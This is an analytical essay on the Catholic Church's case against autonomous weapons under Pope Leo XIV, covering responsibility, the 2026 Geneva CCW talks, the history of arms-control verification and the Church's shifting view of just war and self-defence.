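The Church disagrees with Sparrow about responsibility, although their positions are often grouped together. Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible. The Vatican wrote that people who use AI for a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", and that the systems pursue goals humans gave them, even when nobody can reconstruct how. In the Church's view, responsibility never disappears, although it can become hard to trace and convenient to deny. Refuting Sparrow would therefore not refute Leo's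 main argument. But it would weaken Leo's first criterion as a reason for a ban, because if the law can identify a responsible person for every autonomous weapon, every such weapon meets that criterion.

### Has the commander already decided?

If machines are only tools, as popes have repeatedly insisted, they can't take a decision away from anyone. Michael Robillard similarly argued in "No Such Thing as Killer Robots" (2018) that what looks like a weapon's decision is the delayed result of decisions by the people who designed, programmed and launched it. A commander who orders a drone to attack every armed adult in a valley until noon has decided to kill them, and the drone carries out the order as a shell does.

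This is a strong objection to the way the Church usually speaks. The Church can't easily hold both that a machine can't decide anything and that the trouble with autonomous weapons is that machines decide. But the argument survives if it is restated. The problem with the searching drone is that nobody decides about the particular person it kills. The commander has approved a description, and the drone kills whoever matches it.

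Human armies use descriptions too, as when an officer orders soldiers to fire at anyone who crosses a river after dark. But a soldier who sees a child in the water can disobey, and is legally expected to. With the drone, no one is present to make that exception, so it is made only if the designers thought of it in advance.

A shell can't make exceptions either, as Robillard's side can point out, but an observer usually chooses where it lands and has recently seen the place. A drone that searches for six hours over 50 square kilometres attacks people the commander knew nothing about at launch. A land mine is a more extreme case, since it may kill someone who wasn't born when a soldier buried it. The degree to which a commander has decided on a death therefore depends on the size of the area, the time since anyone looked, and how narrow the target description is.

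The Church's language is more absolute than this. It treats a lethal decision as either handed over to a machine or not, which suits a ban but gives little guidance on weapons like the Harpy. Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that oversight must cover a system's entire life, not only the moment of attack. That fits the objection, because people make some of the most important decisions during design and testing. The risk is that an army could say its years of careful testing were human control and that nobody needed to watch during the attack.

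### What better machines would and wouldn't change

Some objections to autonomous weapons concern the current limits of the technology, and progress could resolve them. For example, the weapons can mistake farmers for fighters, and a neural network's output is difficult to explain, although researchers may not solve that second problem soon. The Holy See also warns that opposing algorithms could interact and escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. That risk also depends on how engineers design and test the systems, but it is harder to fix because neither side will let the other test its weapons.

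Other objections would remain even if the weapons were more reliable. Nobody would consider the individual who dies, and the weapon couldn't be held responsible for the death. Greater reliability may also make war more tempting, since leaders are more willing to use a weapon that works.

The Vatican's own texts differ slightly on whether a machine could ever acquire moral judgment. *Antiqua et nova* says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and the word "currently", taken alone, would make the objection temporary. Balestrero's phrase "no matter how complex" rules out future machines too. The rest of *Antiqua et nova* is closer to his view, because it ties moral judgment to having a body, a personal history and a relationship with God. People who don't share that account of human beings have less reason to rule out a machine with a conscience. But a machine with a conscience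 could refuse to fire, so an army that wanted obedient weapons might not want it.

There is also a secular argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. In a 2015 paper, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser compared an autonomous weapon to a soldier who takes no pleasure in hurting people but isn't troubled by their suffering, and who perhaps joined up because he loves following orders. Even if he followed every rule and hit only lawful targets, many people would think it wrong to send him when a decent soldier was available, because he doesn't kill for the right reasons. A machine has no moral reasons for what it does. The comparison supports Leo's premise about conscience but doesn't fully establish his conclusion, because most people would probably send the callous soldier if he killed far fewer civilians.

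The political version of the argument is shorter and does not rely on a doctrine of the soul. Silverman reports that in August 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. Lawyers have a related tool in the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war that appeals to humanity and the public conscience where treaties have gaps. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mauri uses the clause to assess the Vatican's case.

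In the same encyclical, Leo favours building sound values into AI systems. Francis had already backed this as "algor-ethics", his word for putting ethical limits on algorithms. This is compatible with the view that moral judgment can't be reduced to calculation, because the values belong to people. Leo wrote that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate and use it", as the Arms Control Association quotes him, so people will build their values into AI whether they do it deliberately or carelessly.

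Software can be programmed not to fire on a school using a good map and a strict rule, without having a conscience. But it can also hold fire when it should shoot. If the ship's gun misidentifies a real missile as an airliner and doesn't fire, sailors may die. An officer therefore needs the authority to overrule it and the duty to answer for the result.

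## How far can treaties limit AI weapons?

No treaty deals specifically with AI weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. On 21 November 2026, five days before Leo's address, states meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate one. They decided instead to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and to settle later whether it will be legally binding. Past arms control suggests that rivals can limit their weapons without trusting each other if each can check what the other is doing, but autonomous weapons are unusually hard to check.

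### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. The Swiss Mission in Geneva lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth.

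The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires consensus, so a single state can block any agreement, as *Killerroboter* (2026) in the Swiss weekly WOZ explains. The Holy See joined the convention in 1997 and formally has the same power to block as the United States. The Guardian, cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its latest protocol dates from 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war and doesn't ban any weapon.

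At the convention's five-year review in December 2021, members couldn't agree to start negotiations on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Russia, India and the United States doubted that a new treaty was needed, and the United States had argued that the weapons might have benefits such as precision (Cyprus Mail, 2021). In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts a narrower task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were not to prejudge the instrument's nature, so their text might become a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

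### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines autonomous weapons, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, requires human judgment and control, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

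In March the draft had called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Under that wording, an army could supervise a ship's gun on the open sea less closely than a drone over a town. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves armies to judge their own context.

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a version of this in 2021. Its proposal would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons designed or used to attack people. It would limit what types of target other autonomous weapons can attack, and where and for how long they can operate. It would also require people to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

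The Holy See's proposal has the same two tiers, including a ban on weapons that target people. In September 2023 the Holy See also backed an international organisation for AI that would help countries share peaceful uses of the technology. It has joined the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and nuclear weapons.

The experts' text is weaker than either proposal. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, the Washington Post found. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that ethics play a part in their use, and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The two countries each sent about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries sent.

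The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has requirements similar to some that the diplomats deleted. The Pentagon was rewriting that directive at the time. The United States was therefore refusing to promise other countries some of what it had already ordered its own forces to do, perhaps because it might soon want to change those orders.

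Austria told the September meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations". France listed what the text still lacked, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on systems that change their own mission parameters. If modified weapons don't need a new review, an army could alter a weapon after approving it and use it without checking that it is still lawful.

### Large majorities, small commitments

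The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority, so no single state can block them, but they aren't binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it and India voted against it.

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had changed sides, and India no longer voted against the call.

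Support for a binding treaty is smaller than the majority suggests, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. Three weeks later, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a legally binding instrument or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Guterres, for the UN, and Spoljaric, for the ICRC, first appealed together in October 2023, asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In den Bosch said in March 2026 that states would realistically miss that date. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported Guterres and Spoljaric's second appeal on 25 August. They argued that weapons technology had moved further ahead of the law since their first appeal. Silverman quotes them as calling the November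 conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations. Leo appealed to the same states on 30 October.

### What happened in Geneva in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with an argument about procedure. Russia wanted to change the rules so observers such as the European Union couldn't speak. WOZ reports that the talks on autonomous weapons therefore moved into informal sessions closed to the public. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russia using the same tactic two years earlier.

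The Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed to the members 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) tracks how the wording changed. He favours a treaty, but much of what he reports is the wording itself.

| Date | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
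| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The last change removed both tiers of the Holy See's request. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States had also worked to weaken the text during the week, so it's unclear whether it would have accepted the 2:00 version if Russia had.

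The result resembles a compromise that Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss official, drafted on the first evening and showed to his Peruvian colleague. He proposed that states prepare for negotiations now and decide later whether the agreement should be legally or only politically binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

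The new task goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the experts must now write a whole instrument and not only its elements. But any member can still block the instrument from becoming a protocol in 2028.

Russia told the September meeting that existing law already covers AI weapons, that they might reduce harm, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further limits. It agreed that people should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

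India asked for more time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". China said it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, which commits it to little. In 2018 China had called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would still allow almost every weapon that armies want.

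Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

These seven could now try to write a treaty outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban themselves, and they signed the Ottawa Convention the following year. Other states banned cluster munitions this way in 2008. Such a treaty can be strict because states that oppose it stay out of the negotiations. For the same reason, it wouldn't bind the countries with the most advanced AI weapons. South Africa, India, South Korea and Russia all warned against leaving the CCW, and South Africa, unlike Russia, wants negotiations.

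### Rivals that signed without trusting each other

John XXIII taught that nobody can stop the arms race unless disarmament reaches people's souls, and Leo repeated this on 26 November. A treaty signed less than four months after John's encyclical seems to be a counterexample. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them had to trust the others, because aircraft and ground stations could detect radioactive debris from far away.

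The example also gives John some support. In June President Kennedy had asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union, which is roughly what John wanted. The treaty also didn't stop the arms race, as both superpowers kept testing underground and built many more warheads. But the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments into negotiating, whereas John treated fear mainly as an obstacle.

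The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" at the signing.

Reagan's officials took the "verify" in "trust, but verify" more seriously than the "trust". Inspectors visited bases at short notice, watched missiles burn or explode, and lived outside a factory in the other country to check what came out. There might have been no treaty if Gorbachev hadn't changed his mind about a great deal by then. But many of the Americans didn't rely on his sincerity, and the inspections meant they didn't have to.

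Chemical weapons are a better test, because more countries took part and some of them had caught others lying. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that neither had any. In 1997, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes. Pakistan still joined a few months later. India destroyed its stockpile under international inspection by 2009, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared by then.

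The convention has not prevented every use of chemical weapons. Syria went on using them after joining in 2013, and in 2018 Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, according to the British government. Still, nobody has rebuilt the huge arsenals of the Cold War. One reason is good inspections, and another is that gas is of little use to modern armies against soldiers with masks, so they gave up less by banning it than they would have by banning missiles.

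### Limits that failed when relations worsened

The same record includes agreements that rivals signed and later abandoned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, citing Russia's alleged violation and the fact that China, which had never been a party, was free to build the missiles the United States had given up.

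New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and blamed American hostility. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

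Withdrawals from the landmine ban are some of the clearest evidence for John's view. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Al-Monitor attributes the withdrawals to threats from Russia, which had never joined the ban. The five countries had no quarrel with the other members and hadn't discovered any cheating.

The countries therefore abandoned the commitment out of fear of Russia, as John would have expected. The failure to meet his other condition, that countries disarm simultaneously, explains their decision at least as well. Poland had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and a change of heart in Poland would not have altered that. Finland would probably have stayed in the treaty if Russia had joined and let inspectors in.

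Worsening relations can't be the whole explanation, however. Five countries bordering Russia or Belarus left the landmine ban but stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though they were equally afraid of Russia in both cases. Their generals thought mines would help stop an invasion and didn't think gas would. Armies have a strong interest in autonomous drones, which suggests that a ban on them would be closer to the landmine case.

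### Why autonomy is harder to verify than missiles

Inspectors under the INF Treaty looked for large metal objects. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile had a first stage that looked much like that of the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, so the Americans stationed inspectors at the factory gate in Votkinsk to X-ray the big canisters as they left. This was expensive and intrusive, but the Soviets couldn't change a missile's width when an inspector arrived.

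A drone can become an autonomous weapon without any physical change. Suppose its software finds vehicles in its video and asks an operator to approve one before it attacks. If an engineer removes the request for approval, the drone still has the same frame, camera, processor and explosive, and a photograph or an X-ray would show no difference. The engineer can reverse the change just as easily.

An army could defeat an inspection by loading approved software onto its drones before the inspectors arrive and restoring the banned software after they leave. If each drone takes a technician five minutes, 50 technicians could reset 10,000 drones in about 17 hours. New START gave the host country at least 32 hours' notice before inspectors landed, which would be enough time.

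Reading the code wouldn't solve the problem either. Armies keep targeting software secret because an enemy who knew how it recognised a tank could disguise one. Even if inspectors saw the code, they would have to confirm that the drones at the front were running the same version, and they could learn little from a neural network's code about which objects it would attack.

This problem caused trouble before the current generation of AI. Russia complained that the American launchers for missile interceptors in Romania could also fire cruise missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment, which Russia had no good way to confirm. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the American military fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The launch shows why the reply didn't reassure Russia, though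 it doesn't prove that the launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one way round this. Armies would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record secret but give the treaty's inspectors a short digital fingerprint computed from it. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, the army would hand over the record and the inspectors would check that it still matched the fingerprint.

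The method would expose an army that edited its records afterwards, but not one that faked them at the time or never filed them, and many drones don't come back. A treaty could also require a working radio link to an operator, which is at least a piece of hardware. But armies want autonomous drones largely because the enemy jams those links.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also had to deal with materials that have peaceful uses, such as chlorine, which purifies water but can kill people. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, with exceptions for peaceful uses, and requires factories to declare the quantities of the most dangerous ones. A drone treaty could adopt the rule about purposes, but the rule about quantities would be harder to adopt, because a poison gas attack takes tonnes of material, while an army needs only one copy of a program.

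States sometimes accept limits that nobody can inspect. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It has no inspectors, although tanks and aircraft carry lasers for measuring distance. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, and no army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon. They were easy to give up because soldiers have many better ways to stop an enemy.

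A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably have to work through military lawyers, export controls, officers who refuse to use the weapons, and the shame of exposure. It could restrain armies that care about the law, but it would do much less to restrain a government that was losing a war.

### To sign a limit, to keep it, or to end the arms race

Rivals can sign a limit on weapons without a change of heart, as India and Pakistan showed with chemical weapons. If John's claim about souls means otherwise, it is false, and the failure in Geneva doesn't support it. In September, American and Russian diplomats cooperated quite well to weaken the experts' text, though their governments deeply distrust each other. Both wanted to keep a useful weapon. Some of that desire may come from fear of what China or the other will build, but Washington and Moscow could have reached a deal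 without better relations if they had seen their interests differently.

The claim could also mean that rivals need a change of heart to keep to a limit they have signed. The record partly supports this. The INF Treaty, New START and the landmine ban all lost members or lapsed when governments became more hostile or afraid. But the Chemical Weapons Convention survived the same hostility. To stay in a treaty, governments seem to need only enough evidence that the other side is complying and a belief that the banned weapon wouldn't help them much, which is less than John asked for.

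This second reading is more plausible for AI weapons than for missiles. Inspection lets governments keep agreements with rivals they don't trust, but there is no good way yet to inspect weapons for autonomy. A government that can't check has to rely on the other side's self-interest or its good faith. Self-interest may be enough if the weapons prove unreliable or attack their own side. But if they work well, a treaty would depend on trust more than most arms-control agreements have.

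The most demanding reading of "integral disarmament" is that only a change of heart can end an arms race. This is closest to what John XXIII wrote, and it best fits the limited evidence. After the 1963 test ban, the nuclear powers that signed it kept testing underground, and the INF Treaty left thousands of longer-range weapons in place. Countries that have stopped arming against each other, such as France and Germany, have usually also changed how they see each other. But France and Germany also had allies, shared markets and a common enemy, so it's hard to say how much the change of heart contributed.

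Even in these cases, trust didn't always come first. In 1817, two years after the War of 1812 ended, Britain and the United States agreed to keep only a few small warships on the Great Lakes. Both went on building forts along the border for decades and lost interest in them only gradually. The treaty was still in place after the distrust had faded, which is roughly the outcome John XXIII hoped for from contact and negotiation.

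Argentina and Brazil came closer to John's order of events. Both had secret nuclear programmes under military governments and suspected each other of wanting a bomb. In 1987 and 1988, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency to inspect their nuclear material. The agency still carries out inspections, and the two countries have remained on good terms.

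## Does the call leave room for armed self-defence?

The call leaves room for a country to fight off an attack, though Leo XIV hasn't defined where self-defence ends. He did not mention self-defence on 26 November 2026, but at his audience the day before he repeated that governments have a right to legitimate defence. *Magnifica Humanitas* protects that right in paragraph 192, in the same sentence that calls just war theory "outdated". Catholics have argued about that sentence since May.

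### The conditions for a just war

Just war theory sets conditions for when states may go to war and how they must fight. Augustine, a North African bishop who died in 430, laid its foundations, and Leo belongs to the Augustinian order. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas listed three conditions for going to war: a ruler with proper authority must wage it, the enemy must deserve it because of some wrong, and the ruler must intend to do good or prevent evil. A king who met these conditions could attack first, for instance to recover a stolen province.

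The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, dates from 1992 and considers only defence. Paragraph 2309 has four conditions, which must all hold at once:

1. The damage the aggressor does is lasting, grave and certain.
2. Every other way of ending it is impractical or ineffective.
3. There are serious prospects of success.
4. Using arms won't cause evils and disorders graver than the evil to be removed.

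Other rules cover conduct, above all that armies must not attack civilians. An army can have a just cause and still fight unjustly.

Under the Catechism, those responsible for the common good judge whether the four conditions hold. In practice that means governments, and most complaints about the theory start from the fact that a government wanting to go to war also decides whether the war is permitted.

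### What popes have called out of date since 1944

Earlier popes had used such language. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a ‘noble mission’* quotes Pius XII, who in 1944 rejected as outdated the view that war is an "apt and proportionate" way to settle disputes between countries. In *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII wrote that in an age of atomic power it no longer made sense to treat war as a way of repairing violated rights.

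Both popes rejected war as a tool for settling disputes and righting wrongs, which Aquinas had allowed. Neither sentence is about a country fighting off an invasion. The Second Vatican Council dealt with that case in 1965 and kept the right of defence, while calling for "an entirely new attitude" to war. When Leo XIV quoted both passages at his audience, he added that the right of defence shows the need for international bodies that can intervene effectively on behalf of the oppressed.

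Francis went further in *Fratelli Tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on human fraternity. He wrote that it has become "very difficult" to call a war just by criteria worked out centuries ago. In a note quoted in an essay on longform.social, he said that Augustine had forged a concept of just war that "we no longer uphold in our own day". Yet he evidently didn't think he had forbidden Ukraine to fight. In September 2022 he told journalists that sending weapons to Ukraine could be morally acceptable, and that defending one's country was an expression of love for it.

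Paragraph 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas* follows Francis closely. Leo XIV used the word "reaffirm" for his judgment that just war theory is outdated, and said that this judgment leaves intact the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". He complained that people have too often used the theory "to justify any kind of war", and said that humanity has better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. His footnote quotes Francis's warning that people easily interpret the right of defence too broadly and then use it to excuse even "preventive" attacks.

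Leo doesn't explain "in the strictest sense". Any reading would allow a country to shoot at invading troops and forbid it to bomb a neighbour that might attack in ten years. Britain's declaration of war in 1939 is a harder case, because Britain was responding to Germany's invasion of Poland and had not itself been attacked. A very literal reading would rule that war out. Leo's remark about defending the oppressed suggests that he would accept the defence of others, at least by an international body. John Paul II did accept it, writing in 2000 that when attackers threaten a civilian population and peaceful means have failed, it is "legitimate and even obligatory" to take measures to "disarm the aggressor". He meant disarming by force if necessary, which is very different from a peace that disarms people by posing no threat.

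### A break with tradition, or a change of name?

In *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition* (September 2026), Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington wrote of "tremendous progress" in moving peacebuilding, multilateralism and nonviolence towards the centre of Catholic teaching. He also called the Catechism's teaching on the subject "unfortunate", according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal McElroy sees peacebuilding as eclipsing just war tradition*. Religion News Service reported that a Vatican study group had already found the old frameworks for both just war and legitimate defence "increasingly inadequate".

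Even McElroy, who said the Church had recognised that "basically no war is just", accepted that "there are times when military force is morally legitimate" (USCCB, *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*). Somebody has to decide when those times are, and it is hard to see how they could do so without asking about last resort, proportion and the safety of civilians.

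Tobias Winright, a moral theologian at Maynooth in Ireland, argues in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026) that the encyclical is continuous with just war theory because it uses the theory's traditional criteria. It calls armed force a last resort (paragraph 197), insists on distinguishing combatants from non-combatants (paragraph 199) and mentions proportionality (paragraph 203). Winright credits this observation to the philosopher Gregory Reichberg. He also cites Anna Rowlands, a theologian who helped to present the encyclical, who said that it "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory and sets it among wider criteria for building peace.

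Leo has used the just war criteria himself. On 6 June 2026, on his way to Madrid, he said of the American and Israeli war that "In Iran, the criteria for a just war are not present", according to Dawn's *‘Criteria for a just war not present’ in US-Israel war on Iran* (2026). He then cast doubt on the theory itself, saying it came from centuries when nobody could imagine today's weapons. Differing translations of the first remark have added to the confusion. Roberts's *Pope moves to clarify when wars are justified* (2026) quotes it as "The notion of a just war no longer applies", while Letters from Leo's *“No Just War” in Iran* notes that the Vatican's official English version limits it to Iran.

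Some Catholics object even if Leo meant only to discourage abuse. Phil Lawler, a conservative American commentator, generally admired the encyclical but wrote the day after its release that he was "dismayed" by paragraph 192. In *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*, Lawler (2026) acknowledges the precedent of Pius XII. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* argues that Leo has stepped away from almost two thousand years of Church history and from his own Augustinian tradition. Gerald Murray, a New York priest and canon lawyer, said that the truth of a moral proposition doesn't depend on the date. In an interview by Pentin (2026), *From Augustine to Auschwitz*, the historian of philosophy John Rist argued that events from the fall of Rome to the Second World War show the need for moral clarity about war.

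Murray is right about principles, but whether a war satisfies them depends on facts, including the weapons available. The Catechism says that the power of modern weapons weighs very heavily in judging the fourth condition. Under the same rule, a war that would have been proportionate with muskets may not be with missiles. The objectors have a better point about abuse. If leaders misuse a set of conditions, removing it makes the misuse harder to criticise. Leo's criticism of the Iran war would have been weaker if he could only have said that he opposed it.

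Lugo (2026), in *¿Desactualizada u obsoleta?*, asks whether Leo meant that just war doctrine is "outdated" and needs updating, or "obsolete" and should be abandoned. The first sense fits the encyclical better. The Catechism lists the traditional elements of just war doctrine as its conditions for legitimate defence, so Leo can't easily discard those conditions and keep the right of defence. He seems to have dropped the doctrine's name and the presumption that a government invoking it is probably entitled to do so.

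The Vatican hasn't settled the matter. The Catholic Herald reported that the subject disappeared from the original schedule of the June consistory, a meeting of cardinals. But Aleteia (2026) wrote that Leo had explicitly asked for it and that Cardinal Víctor Fernández, the Vatican's head of doctrine, spoke about it there. Fernández condemned the use of just war arguments for preventive wars, according to Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*. McElroy expected more theological study. In November, *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* (Mathis, 2026) still described the Church's task as finding a "successor theory".

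### How Washington, soldiers and Ukrainians responded

Leo's quarrel with Washington began before the encyclical. In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, he said that Christ's disciples are never on the side of those who once wielded the sword and now drop bombs. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, replied that the pope should be "careful" about theology and cited the long just war tradition. House Speaker Mike Johnson also invoked just war theory. Winright complains that neither man addressed the theory's principles.

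In April, James Massa, the US bishops' doctrine chairman, defended Leo by saying that he "carefully references" the just war tradition (USCCB, *U.S. Bishops’ Chairman on Doctrine Issues Clarification on Just War Theory*). The following month, Leo called just war theory outdated in his encyclical. Still, both statements are aimed at world leaders' use of the theory to justify going to war. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told Reuters that this was Leo's concern, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

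Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army officer, objected on 4 June. In *Pope Leo is wrong about just war*, Maginnis (2026) writes that AI makes the theological case for just war especially urgent now. He has a point, since soldiers who use new weapons need rules for them, and forgiveness doesn't provide those rules. In August Leo told members of Portugal's military diocese that they had "the noble mission of defending the sovereignty of the Fatherland". The Catholic Herald took this as evidence that he had not become a pacifist. It is quite good evidence, because pacifists don't usually praise armies for defending their countries.

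Ukrainians had already had this argument with Pope Francis in March 2024, after a Swiss broadcaster published an interview in which he praised the courage of "the white flag" and of negotiating. Dmytro Kuleba, then foreign minister, answered that Ukraine's flag was yellow and blue and that the country would never raise another. Sviatoslav Shevchuk, the head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, said that nobody in Ukraine was thinking of surrender. Winright writes that his Ukrainian students still see a place, sadly, for just war theory.

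Leo has been more careful. On the flight to Madrid, shortly after Vladimir Putin had refused to meet Zelensky, he said "I am worried for Ukraine", Religion News Service reported. His encyclical calls any attempt to eliminate or subjugate a nation "gravely immoral". It would be odd to condemn the subjugation of a nation and also forbid that nation to resist, though the condemnation gives a Ukrainian commander no guidance on how to fight.

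### May a country under attack use AI-guided weapons?

Leo's teaching may leave room for armed self-defence, as long as people still decide whom to kill. In paragraph 197 he demands "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, which would be unnecessary if he meant to forbid all of it. Ukraine's small attack drones seem acceptable because their operators mark a vehicle before software steers the last stretch. Software that ranks targets is also acceptable if officers have the time and information to reject its rankings. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is clearly acceptable because it doesn't target people.

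A drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them on its own is different, and being invaded doesn't make using one permissible. Leo's 30 October appeal for human oversight, as Silverman reports it, makes no exception for defenders. This follows the old distinction between a just cause and just conduct, under which even an invaded army may not shoot prisoners.

Following the rule can put a defending army at a disadvantage. Suppose it launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them before an operator has marked a target. The army loses the use of those 60, while an invader that ignores the rule can let its drones keep looking for targets and attacking them. Fibre-optic cables can reduce the loss. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on long cables, which jamming doesn't affect, although a cable limits the drone's range and sometimes snags.

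A losing army might claim an emergency. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Britain could bomb German cities while a Nazi victory seemed imminent, although the bombing would otherwise have been murder. The Church rejects that exception, and the Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities as a crime. But a general who is about to lose a province may find a rule against autonomous drones much harder to accept than the rule against bombing cities, which saves civilians. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, the drone rule only ensures that someone has considered the enemy soldier before he dies.

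There is also a tension with the Catechism's third condition, which requires serious prospects of success. If a country has such prospects only with weapons the Church forbids, a strict reader could conclude that it may not fight at all. That seems too harsh. In the winter of 1939 Finland had little chance of defeating the Soviet Union. It lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence, which many Finns would have counted as success.

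### Does restraint reward the less scrupulous?

Strategists who call themselves realists object more generally that if decent governments give up a weapon and ruthless ones don't, the ruthless ones gain. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It's unclear whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, but few governments will conclude from Ukraine's experience that giving up weapons is safe.

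Being more scrupulous than a rival doesn't always do a country so much harm. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast programme to make them after both countries had signed a ban. The United States was not noticeably weakened, largely because it had other ways to deter an attack.

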